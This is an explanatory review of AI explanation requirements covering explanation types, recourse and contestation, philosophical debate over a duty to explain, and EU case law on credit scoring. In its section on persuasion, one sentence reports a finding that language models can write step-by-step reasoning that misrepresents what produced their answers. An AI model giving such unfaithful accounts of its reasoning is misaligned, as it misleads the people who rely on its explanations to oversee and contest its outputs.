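# Explanation Requirements for AI Systems: Costs and Effects on Human Agency

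## Kinds of explanation and kinds of human agency

An explanation requirement is a rule that someone must give reasons for an AI system's output, either every time or when a person asks. Such rules appear in statutes, contracts and design standards. They usually bind the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions, such as a bank that scores loan applicants or a hospital whose doctors take dosage advice from software.

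Supporters of explanation requirements often appeal to human agency, meaning a person's ability to understand, influence and answer for what happens to them or through them. An explanation that strengthens one of these abilities may do nothing for another. "Explanation" is also a loose term. ISO (2025), the international standards organisation, notes in a technical specification that the field uses "explainability", "interpretability" and sometimes "transparency" for overlapping ideas. It uses explainability as the umbrella term and defines it as the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The definition specifies an audience because an engineer may be able to follow reasons that a patient cannot.

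### What an explanation can be about

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn et al., 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as any evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or the process behind it. The output depends on the task. A loan system's output is an approval or a refusal, and an automated car's output can be its navigation.

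A global explanation describes how a system treats its inputs in general, while a local explanation accounts for a single output, such as one applicant's refusal. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, distinguishes process-based explanations, which show that the deployer followed good practice in designing and running the system, from outcome-based explanations, which set out in plain language what happened in a particular case. The two distinctions differ, since a global explanation need not be process-based. For example, a list of the factors that a credit model weighs most heavily is global, but it gives no information about who checked the training data.

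Explanations also differ in where they come from. An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a regression that adds up a few weighted inputs, is simple enough for a person to follow its actual calculation. Phillips and colleagues point out that a regression's weights explain how it treats everyone, and that putting one person's figures into it explains that person's result. Many systems are too large to follow in this way. Their deployers can use a post-hoc explanation, an account of an output that a separate method computes after the fact, without simplifying the model. Some of these methods feed the model chosen inputs and study its outputs, so they need no access to its internals.

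A post-hoc explanation can therefore be wrong about the model it describes. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what produced the output. Phillips and colleagues call this explanation accuracy and distinguish it from the accuracy of the decision. A lender may refuse an applicant who would have defaulted and still give a false account of why. In Phillips and colleagues' scheme, the principle that a system should supply explanations sets no standard of quality. Separate principles cover whether the recipient understands the explanation and whether it is accurate, so a rule that demanded only "an explanation" would not require it to be understandable or accurate.

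Three forms of explanation recur in the research:

- A feature attribution assigns each input a share of the output, for instance how much of a low credit score came from missed payments.
- A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what change in the input would have produced a different output. An everyday version is that a traveller who had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier would have caught the train.
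- Stated reasoning is text in which a language-based model gives reasons for its output or action, such as a sentence about a pedestrian that a driving system produces as it brakes.

Attributions and counterfactuals can give a reader different facts about the same decision. An applicant's age might account for much of a score, but applicants can't change their age, so a counterfactual meant to help them get a different result would have to involve another factor.

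### Who receives explanations

The affected person is the subject of a decision, such as a refused borrower. The supervising user receives the system's advice and decides whether to follow it. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (Mansi, Kim and Riedl, 2026) found a similar division in how nine doctors and five teachers talked about AI tools at work. In one of the paper's examples, a system recommends 30 mg of penicillin, the doctor prescribes 50 mg, and the patient's pain eases. The recommendation is the output, the prescription is the decision, and the relief is the outcome. The doctor needs an explanation before deciding, while the patient may want one afterwards that covers the doctor's judgement as much as the software's output.

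*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) divides supervising users into humans "in the loop", who validate every output before anyone acts on it, and humans "on the loop", who monitor the system and can stop it. Its category of affected persons includes individuals, businesses, and organisations that represent workers or consumers.

A passenger in a self-driving car fits neither role well. The car's choices affect the passenger within seconds, so objecting afterwards cannot change the manoeuvre, and in some vehicles the passenger has no way to intervene.

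Auditors and courts examine a system from outside, often after something has gone wrong. They may require rigorous, formal documentation, and *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that this can conflict with the simplicity end users want. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), reports a similar grouping: decision-makers need appropriate trust, affected groups need a way to improve or contest their result, and regulators need material to audit. A single refusal may therefore need two or three separate explanations.

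### Four forms of agency

Recourse is getting a better outcome by changing one's own circumstances, while accepting that the decision was correct. A borrower who is refused a loan, pays off a credit card and applies again is using recourse. Contestation is getting a decision reviewed and reversed on the ground that it was wrong.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish recourse from contestation in terms of whether the applicant would repay, which a lender cannot observe in advance. In recourse, the applicant accepts the prediction of default and tries to change both the prediction and whether they would repay. In contestation, the applicant maintains that they would have repaid all along and wants the lender to change the decision accordingly.

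They also separate two ways for a decision to be wrong. Let *p(x)* be the true probability that someone with features *x* repays, and let τ be the threshold above which the lender approves. A refusal is wrong in one sense if the applicant would have repaid, and the lender accepts some mistakes of this kind in advance when it chooses τ. A refusal is wrong in another sense if the applicant's true figures put *p(x)* above τ and the lender refused only because its records were faulty or its model estimated the probability badly. In the second case, the applicant can hold the lender to its own policy without proving that they would repay.

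Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse is cooperative and aims at a future decision, while contestation challenges a past one and is adversarial, since an institution that helps people find its errors may lose their trust or face liability. In their view, information that shows a serious possibility of error is enough to warrant a review, and the affected person does not have to prove the error. They treat defending a model's use across a whole population as a separate task for experts who test and audit the system.

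One of Huang and Grote's cases shows how an explanation can support recourse but not contestation. A hiring model rejects Kenji. He would have got the job with one more year of experience, which is the smallest change that reverses the result by the explanation method's measure of similarity. He would also have got the job had he been white. If the employer tells him only about the experience, he can work another year and reapply, but he has no grounds for a complaint, because experience is a legitimate requirement. The fact about race would give him grounds for a complaint, but he cannot change his race to get the job. Huang and Grote expect this pattern to be common, since the features that decision-makers may not use tend to be ones people cannot easily change. They conclude that no one should hope for a single counterfactual to serve both purposes.

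Informed supervision is a supervising user's ability to tell when to follow a system and when to override it. Its typical failure is overreliance, which means following AI advice when it is wrong. *Accounts, Accountability and Agency for Safe and Ethical AI* (Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield, 2020) describes radiologists in the UK breast screening programme who worked with an early detection tool. The tool marked suspicious areas of a mammogram without giving reasons, so the radiologists came up with their own explanations based on how they had seen it behave. One judged a marker to be an artefact, remarking that the computer often marked things along the edge of the film. Nobody had checked these explanations. Procter and colleagues found them useful at times but warn that they may also mislead.

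The feeling of control, or sense of agency, is the experience that one's actions are producing the effects one sees. Researchers measure it with ratings or through people's perception of time. It can rise without a demonstrated gain in the other three forms. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on responsible engineering, describes a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues in which 62 percent of Facebook users did not know that software selected the posts in their feed. When the researchers followed up, they found that knowing about the selection had not made users more satisfied, but had led them to engage more actively and to feel in control. Active users may also have gained some real influence over their feeds, but the feeling of control is not evidence that they did. Similarly, the questionnaire in *JudgmentLens* (2026), an evaluation of AI help with complex legal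 judgments, measured how much control participants perceived, but not whether they caught errors or relied on the system to the right degree.

### From explanation to action

*Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) uses case studies and thought experiments to examine how explanation and agency are connected. It describes agency as a process in which a person thinks ahead, acts, and observes the result. An explanation helps at the first stage by giving the person a better picture of the system, which makes their next attempt more likely to have the intended effect. On this view, explanation is one of several possible first steps towards agency, and most of its value lies in later encounters with the system.

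The later steps need more than information. Adenuga and Dodge cite four things that affect how much control a person has: whether relevant actions are available, how closely those actions bear on the outcome, whether the person can predict what an action will do, and whether they can trace an outcome to its cause. Explanations can help with the last two, but they do not create actions that the system doesn't offer.

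Adenuga and Dodge imagine a taxi service that lets drivers veto riders. The veto gives drivers more agency and riders less, and a rider who is vetoed several times, perhaps because their name suggests a particular culture, waits longer. The service could explain each veto, but Adenuga and Dodge ask why it should if the rider can do nothing in response. They also say the case for explaining grows stronger as the vetoes and the waiting increase, and they leave this tension unresolved.

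The research literature also identifies few actions that people can take in response to explanations. *Why Don't You Do Something About It?* (Mansi and Riedl, 2023) draws on 11 survey papers to list ten kinds of information that explanations can contain and what people might do in response. It found a broad range of changes in belief, but only seven ways of interacting with the explanation system and six actions outside it, such as asking another person for help or ceasing to use the system. Doctors and teachers interviewed by Mansi and colleagues described more actions, 60 in all, based on 12 categories of information, but some of these were also changes of mind. One doctor, asked what they would do with information about the variables in a model, answered, "I think I would trust the application more."

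People sometimes get the explanation they need without the deployer's help. The grocery delivery service Shipt replaced a pay formula its workers understood with an opaque algorithm. Workers then anonymously sent screenshots of their payment histories to an outside tool, which pooled the data and showed each worker how their pay had changed. Adenuga and Dodge treat this as collective agency because no single worker's payslips would have revealed the pattern.

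Designers can also give users a feeling of control without actual control. Adenuga and Dodge call this illusory agency, citing the buttons at pedestrian crossings and the close-door buttons in lifts. They would permit it only where little is at stake, and only as an addition to real control. Illusory agency also complicates measurement. They argue that there is no direct measure of the agency a person actually has and that self-reports capture only what the person perceives, so a researcher who relies on a questionnaire may be unable to tell a working button from a dummy.

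### Accountability

Accountability means having to answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a court that can award damages. Contestation depends on it, because a complaint is useless unless somebody has to respond. The ICO's six types of explanation include a "responsibility explanation", which covers who is accountable at each stage of a system's design and use, and whom to contact for a human review. Without that information, a refused applicant might know exactly why the model scored them as it did but not whom to complain to. *Transparency and Accountability* warns against blaming "the algorithm", since a system's faults trace back to people who built it, tested it or chose to use it.

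Supervising users are also accountable, and explanations can add to their burden. In the screening programme that Procter and colleagues studied, the radiographer and two radiologists wrote comments on a shared form so that each could follow and question the others' judgements. An AI tool's reasons could contribute to that exchange, but they would also leave a record that an employer could use to hold staff to account. A doctor who overrode a well-explained warning would have more to justify than one who had seen only an unexplained marker.

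### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores each applicant on three figures, with income and debt in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − 2 × late payments − 0.3 × debt

The lender approves anyone who scores 12 or above. The model is interpretable because a reader of the formula can see that each late payment lowers the score by two points for every applicant. One applicant has an income of 30, two late payments and a debt of 10. The score is 15 − 4 − 3 = 8, so the lender refuses the loan.

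## Arguments for and against a duty to explain

The lender in this example could show the applicant the formula and the three figures, or send a one-line refusal. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about whether the applicant has a moral claim to more than the result. The reasons they give also affect what an explanation should contain, since applicants need different information to seek recourse than to contest the decision.

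### Informed self-advocacy

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) bases the duty on what she calls informed self-advocacy, a group of abilities people need when they deal with institutions: making their interests known to those who set the rules, planning their conduct around the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes and unfairness. Planning around the rules is close to recourse, and holding decision-makers to account includes contestation.

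One of her cases is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to evaluate its teachers. The city used the results in deciding whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. They had no way to work towards a better score or to show that a score was wrong.

Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy wherever they cannot avoid an institution that has authority over them.
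2. Opaque rules and algorithms threaten that interest.
3. Explanations protect it better than the alternatives do.
4. The cost of explanations is one that nobody could reasonably refuse to bear.

She concludes that people have a right to explanations from such institutions. Private firms can count as unavoidable if they control goods that people can hardly do without. The argument also covers bureaucracies that use no software.

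Vredenburgh argues that people need two kinds of information. They need to know the relevant rule and the main reasons for it so they can hold institutions accountable and have a say in the rules. They also need to know what generally produces the result the institution wants, such as what tends to make borrowers repay, so they can plan. Neither kind requires explaining how the software processed one person's data.

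An objector could say that people need only evidence that something went wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. The objector could cite the case of Kyle Behm. He applied for several low-skill service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. The applications involved personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest grade. Behm had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, although no employer had explained its decision.

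Vredenburgh replies that most applicants have no lawyer in the family and would not have understood what the score meant. She draws a comparison with employers who use credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. An applicant who knows only that she was rejected because of her credit score cannot tell that the employer used it to judge her trustworthiness, or that it is a poor measure of trustworthiness. The reply is convincing about what applicants don't know, but Behm's case also supports another remedy, free legal advice. His father provided legal expertise rather than the employers' reasons, and a free adviser might have done the same for someone else.

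Explanations tailored to each person would force deployers to collect more data and document every decision in detail. General explanations cost less but may be too vague to use. Vredenburgh therefore proposes that deployers owe people a high-level description of their rules, and that the right to explanation includes free access to experts and advocates who can apply that description to a person's case.

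An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows that people can sometimes correct a decision when they know only the general rule behind it. The system spread each claimant's annual income evenly over the fortnights of the year. If someone earned 26,000 dollars in 13 fortnights of seasonal work and claimed benefits in the other 13, the system treated them as earning 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those in which they earned nothing. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without knowing how the software had handled their own file. In Indiana, by contrast, claimants needed a person to explain their own case. After the state automated welfare eligibility, they received notices that cited a "failure to cooperate", and they had no caseworker to tell them which document or signature was missing.

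Some systems are too complex for even an expert to describe accurately in simple rules. Vredenburgh argues that the duty to explain these systems depends on the stakes. She would rule out opaque procedures that distribute serious harms or entitlements if people have no chance to learn how to comply. She would accept more abstract explanations for benefits such as jobs, as long as applicants are equally well placed to use them.

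Cordasco and Véliz doubt that self-advocacy can support a right this general. An explanation serves self-advocacy only if it is true and someone can check it independently. But in open-ended decisions, people discover the right criteria as they go, and requiring reliable, checkable reasons would make their decisions worse. Choosing which film script to finance might be an example. Cordasco and Véliz would instead base duties to explain on legality, fairness and trust. Their objection is weaker for mortgage lending, where the lender can state its criteria in advance, so Vredenburgh's argument is strongest for rule-bound decisions like this.

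### Due process

Anyone who exercises power over another person must justify it to that person. A state that uses software to revoke a visa exercises power over the visa holder. It therefore owes the visa holder reasons, even if the decision was correct and no appeal would succeed.

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, are sceptical about explaining AI systems to end users, but they describe why the law values reasons. People who know the reasons for a decision can prepare a rebuttal and judge whether an appeal is worthwhile. Written reasons also leave a record for a reviewing court. Where there is no further appeal, as with a supreme court's ruling, giving reasons still treats people as autonomous and lets them criticise the reasoning in public.

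Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* gives an example of what happens without explanations, the "Catch and Revoke" policy that the US State Department announced in March 2025. Under the policy, an AI tool reviews foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for terrorist groups, and the department revokes the visas of students the tool identifies. The department reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The government showed the students no evidence, so they could not reply that someone else had written a post or that the tool had misread it.

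Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, agree that institutions owe something to the people they decide about, but think it is a justification rather than an explanation. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An American appeals court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what really moved the judge. Likewise, a hospital that ranks patients for kidney transplants should be able to defend the ranking by appeal to need, the chance of success and equal treatment. Feature attributions from a post-hoc method would not provide that defence.

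Understanding an algorithm does not guarantee trust in it. One hypothetical example is a simple, transparent algorithm that ranks transplant patients on legitimate factors but cuts the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car by a tenth. Patients would understand the algorithm perfectly and trust it less as a result.

The example also supports the other side, because patients lose trust only once they learn what the algorithm counts. If the hospital published a good justification while its software penalised sports cars, it would be defending a rule it did not apply. Babic and colleagues allow a similar exception for courts, since evidence that a judge took a bribe would matter even if the written reasons were sound. A justification therefore needs some check on what the system does. An audit of its results might be enough, without an explanation of every case.

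### Accuracy and oversight

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, opposes a general preference for explainable systems in medicine because a patient may gain more from a correct diagnosis than from an explained one. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) summarizes London's argument before replying to it. Doctors often lack a causal theory of a disease and use treatments because they work. If a hospital picks a less accurate system because it is explainable, some patients will go undiagnosed and others will have needless tests. Hospitals have a duty to prevent such harm, so London concludes that they should put accuracy first where causal knowledge is lacking.

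Babic and colleagues draw a parallel with paracetamol, which people have trusted for decades although scientists still do not fully understand how it relieves pain. That trust depends on clinical trials and on the institutions that approve medicines. London's argument likewise depends on thorough validation, which involves more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates criminality from photographs of faces. Experts would reject it even if it did well in a test, because they have no reason to think that facial structure indicates criminality.

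Some critics call the preference for interpretable medical AI a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) rejects this charge. The charge assumes that explainable systems are less accurate, but studies have not consistently found this.

Buijsman's main reply accepts that outcomes are what matter:

1. A decision procedure is good to the extent that its final decisions are good.
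2. In high-stakes settings a person usually stands between the system's output and the decision, so a system's accuracy does not guarantee good decisions.
3. Without reasons, that person struggles to tell good advice from bad, and the institution struggles to find and correct its mistakes.

Anyone who cares about outcomes therefore has grounds to want explanations.

There is good evidence that accurate advice can fail to improve decisions. In a 2023 experiment by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw advice from a system that was right 86 percent of the time, and could then change their answers. Those who got the advice without explanations were right 55.5 percent of the time before seeing it and 53.9 percent after. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 percent of the time. Too much trust can also make decisions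 worse. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates with AI help. Recruiters with an 85 percent accurate system put in less effort and did worse than those with a 75 percent accurate one.

These experiments show a problem with unexplained advice, but they do not show that explanations solve it. Buijsman acknowledges that people's decisions improved little or not at all when researchers gave them feature attributions or counterfactuals. He answers that the participants also understood the systems no better, so these explanations had failed to explain. This may be right, but it weakens the case for a legal duty, because deployers could comply by using the same methods. A few studies support Buijsman better. In these, researchers designed explanations to make a particular system's answers easy to check, and participants relied less on wrong advice and performed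 better overall.

The claim that explanations help people correct mistakes is also uncertain. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and people could work out why from the moon's shape and colour without seeing inside the system. Buijsman expects explanations to help with subtler errors but admits that hopes for targeted repairs may be partly "wishful thinking", since engineers can often only retrain the system.

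He also concedes that his argument gives no reason to reject an opaque system that still produces better decisions in practice. He proposes requiring an explanation of the decision, not of the model. For example, one sepsis system suggests hypotheses and further tests to doctors without predicting whether the patient has sepsis, so doctors can explain their diagnosis by the test results. A health insurer uses a model to pay straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI help and can therefore explain every rejection. However, the model still determines who waits for a human assessment, and nobody explains that to the claimant. Blackman reaches a compatible conclusion in a review of the medical debate, finding a compelling case against autonomous black boxes but not against every medical AI tool that lacks explanations.

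### The double-standard objection

People are often poor at explaining themselves. A doctor may recognise an illness without being able to say how, and Babic and colleagues note that a judge's true reasons may be hidden even from the judge. Critics say it is inconsistent to accept such decisions from people but demand more of software. Huang and Grote cite John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) for the worry that this double standard could lead to badly designed institutions.

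Vredenburgh's argument largely avoids the objection because it applies equally to an opaque bureaucracy. If officials fail to give usable reasons, her principle calls for better explanations from them too. She would hold algorithms to a standard at least as strict as the one for people, partly because she thinks software explanations are easy to produce. That reason is weakened by the fact that an easily produced explanation may not accurately describe how the software reached its decision.

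Buijsman adds that human explanations can be useful even if they misreport what went on in someone's head. For example, colleagues can assess a doctor's stated reasons and disagree with them. He thinks people probably would not have kept up such a demanding practice unless it improved their decisions, but he does not present this as a finding.

Pamuk questions the comparison itself. A machine-learning system that a government applies to a whole population is more like a new policy than one official's judgement, because it changes who receives benefits and who bears burdens. Citizens expect governments to defend new policies, so expecting them to defend such a system is not a double standard. This reply works best for large public systems. It does little to show that a doctor using a diagnostic tool should explain more than a colleague who works without one.

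Critics have proposed other safeguards, such as assessing a system's effects on society or having independent bodies certify its safety, as regulators do for medicines. Huang and Grote object that these proposals leave out the individual's agency. A certificate shows that a system is generally reliable, but it gives a rejected applicant nothing to use in a complaint.

### Persuasion without information

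Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that a right to explanation could harm the people it is supposed to protect. They say the law requires reasons largely because giving them affects the person deciding. Officials who must write down their reasons take more care, and they worry about their reputation and about being overruled. These pressures don't affect a prediction model. The person affected by the decision gets an approximation of the model, often in a form that only specialists can interpret, from a deployer who may not want the decision challenged. The explanation is still effective at making the decision more acceptable.

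They support this last point with research on placebic explanations, which have the form of a reason but contain no useful information. They cite a 2019 study as evidence that people comply more readily when a computer system offers one. They also cite a 2023 finding that language models can write step-by-step reasoning that misrepresents what produced their answers. A 2017 survey of hundreds of papers found that research on explanations that persuade users or increase their trust was growing fast, while research on explanations that show how a system works had levelled off or declined.

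The argument's point about pressure overlooks the deployer. Although a model cannot feel embarrassed, a bank's managers may drop a variable that they would be embarrassed to name in a refusal letter. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might affect designers and deployers, but they think the effect is probably weak and needs more research.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, published in *The Hastings Center Report*, responds to the objection that such explanations only approximate how a system works. It argues that even approximate explanations can help clinicians understand how a system behaves, make more accurate decisions with it and justify those decisions. This argument fits clinicians better than patients or loan applicants, who have less of the knowledge needed to spot a poor approximation.

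The danger of persuasion is harder to dismiss, because affected people usually cannot tell a faithful explanation from a convincing false one. But it doesn't justify withholding explanations, since lawmakers could require deployers to show that their explanations are faithful and let outside experts test them. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet offer an alternative. Their argument is strongest against rules that require an explanation without requiring anyone to check it.

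### Individual aims and public power

Pamuk sees a political drawback even in a faithful explanation that helps an applicant succeed next time. A counterfactual gives people "power-to", the ability to bring about something they want, but it also gives the institution "power-over", the ability to change how they behave. Recipients learn what to change but not why it matters or whether the procedure is reliable, so they have to take the advice on authority. If the goal is important enough, they can hardly refuse it.

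Child protection agencies already use algorithms to estimate a child's risk of harm at home. Pamuk imagines such an agency using counterfactuals to tell parents how to get their child back. They might have to arrive punctually for appointments, give up alcohol or move house. Parents would do almost anything on the list, even if they couldn't see how it related to the child's safety. The agency would gain influence over their private lives, and the public would learn nothing about whether the algorithm was fair.

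Human social workers set conditions too, but Pamuk replies that parents can question a social worker and argue their case in person, and that a person's reasons are more likely to make sense to them than statistical patterns. She also expects that people who follow an algorithm's advice will make its predictions more accurate and the system harder to reform, though she gives no measurements to support this.

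Pamuk argues that publishing technical details does not solve the problem either, because most citizens need experts to interpret them. Those experts often work for the companies that built the system. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has been unusually open about the tool that helps its staff decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. It shared data and methods and commissioned outside evaluations, but researchers still disagree about whether the tool is biased, and officials have not defended its aims and trade-offs in a public forum that would reach the families most affected.

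Pamuk proposes "system-level justifications", in which officials publicly defend what a system is for, what it optimises and how it distributes benefits and burdens. Under Catch and Revoke, a student given a counterfactual explanation might learn that she would have kept her visa if she had deleted two phrases from her posts. Other students would then censor themselves. For a system-level justification, officials would have to state how the government defined support for terrorism, whose speech it used to train the tool, and how many wrongful revocations it would accept to avoid missing a real case.

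Her strongest example is the formula that the UK government used to predict A-level grades when the pandemic stopped the exams. The formula, which did not use machine learning, combined each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40 percent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. A counterfactual explanation would have been that they needed to rank higher in their school. Because the government explained its choices, including its aim of limiting grade inflation, the public could connect them with the unequal results. Protests followed, and two senior officials left their posts.

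The case shows that public reasons can help people challenge a system together, but it does not isolate the effect of those reasons. A whole year group received its grades at once and could compare them, whereas people refused loans or benefits are scattered and may never meet. Pamuk accepts that her proposal needs an engaged public and officials who face consequences.

Public reasons for a system also cannot replace reasons for individual decisions. A lender may have a fair policy and still refuse someone because of a wrong entry in a file, and a public defence of the policy would not reveal the mistake. Vredenburgh's idea of self-advocacy includes having a say in the rules, so the two approaches can be combined, with public reasons for the system and usable reasons for each refusal.

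### Value judgements and testable claims

Some of these disagreements would remain even if researchers knew all the facts. If two benefit offices made identical decisions but only one gave reasons, defenders of due process would think the other office wronged its claimants, while someone who cares only about outcomes would see no difference. No experiment could settle this, because the outcomes are the same. How many missed diagnoses a society should accept for the sake of explanations is also a value judgement, as is whether courts or public debate should set the standards of fairness. Vredenburgh's test of tolerable cost combines an empirical question about how large the cost is with a value judgement about whether it is reasonable.

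Researchers can test other claims by experiment. They can measure whether explanations improve oversight by comparing people's final decisions with and without them, especially in cases where the AI is wrong. To test whether explanations merely persuade, they can give one group real explanations and another group placebo explanations that convey no real information. If trust rises equally in both groups, the information did not cause the increase. They can also randomly assign refused applicants to receive explanations or not, and count how many wrong decisions each group gets reversed.

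Experiments can also show whether people ask for explanations that would help them, which matters for any rule that provides reasons only on request. Harvard D3, a research institute at Harvard University, describes experiments in which people making decisions with AI avoided explanations that might have confronted them with discrimination. People avoided explanations less when the researchers replaced demographic information with arbitrary details. The experiments also indicated that people undervalue explanations because they do not foresee how the explanations will combine with what they already know.

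It is harder to test whether a duty to explain makes deployers build fairer systems. Researchers would need to compare deployers' choices before and after the duty takes effect, but deployers seldom publish the variables they considered and dropped.

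## What the law requires deployers to explain

Lawmakers in Europe, the United States and Australia introduced explanation requirements without waiting for such evidence. Some of their rules apply only when software makes the whole decision, while others apply whenever it contributes. Some also entitle the affected person to have a human review the case. In the European Union, two judgments about credit scores have settled much of what deployers must explain.

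### The General Data Protection Regulation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, covers controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. A bank that scores its own loan applicants is both a controller and a deployer.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A controller may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.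 A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalised in 2018, human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision, so Article 22 still applies when a clerk simply approves every output.

Article 15(1)(h) contains the duty to explain. Anyone can ask a controller whether it makes automated decisions about them. If it makes decisions of the kind Article 22 covers, it must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for the person. Articles 13 and 14 require controllers to supply the same information without a request when they collect data from the person or obtain it from someone else.

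Scholars disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to explanation. Only recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to have a decision explained. Recitals form the preamble to an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties by themselves. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the articles require less than the recital describes. A controller has to give the Article 13 information when it collects the data, before it makes any decision, so the information can only describe how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it also covers only this general description. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that people can make an Article 15 request after the decision, and that information is meaningful only if it helps them exercise their rights, including the right to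 contest the decision.

### Credit scores as decisions

Before the courts reached that question, they had to settle whether a company that only calculates a score makes a decision. National courts refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what that law means. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the CJEU first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

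SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sent a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ then went to court in Wiesbaden, and the court referred the case to the CJEU.

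The Court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. A score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision, so Article 22 applies to the agency that produced it.

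The court's main reason was to avoid a gap in protection. If it had treated the bank as the only decision-maker, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if no affected person objects.

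The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells hiring scores if employers almost always follow them. But the Court did not specify how often a score must be followed for this reasoning to apply, and it ruled on the facts the Wiesbaden court gave it. A lender that treats a score as one consideration among several could argue that the score does not determine its decisions. Applicants often lack the evidence to rebut this, because they would need to know how often the lender departs from the score.

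### The refused phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, which indicated that she could not afford it.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of its assessment. The agency challenged the order in the Federal Administrative Court, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not yet told her. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court ruled for CK, finding that the agency had not explained how it arrived at her score, or had at least failed to justify withholding that explanation.

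That ruling became final, but the agency gave CK no further information. She asked Vienna's city council, the body responsible for enforcement, to act. The council refused, taking the view that the agency had done enough. CK then sued the council in the Vienna Administrative Court.

To enforce the ruling, the Vienna court had to specify what the agency should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed four items:

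- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had assigned to CK for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check its account. There was reason to check, because the information the agency had sent CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment the operator used had classed her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

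The Vienna court referred its questions to the CJEU in 2022. The CJEU suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA, then ruled on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won in the Federal Administrative Court.

### An intelligible explanation

The judgment largely ended the scholarly dispute. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives the affected person "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced. It reasoned that the information exists mainly so that people can express their view and contest the decision under Article 22(3), which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. The subtitle of the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), includes both aims, that the person must be able to understand the decision and to challenge it.

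The controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to tell which of their data the controller used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, since most people could not follow either. The controller must provide an explanation even if the system is complex.

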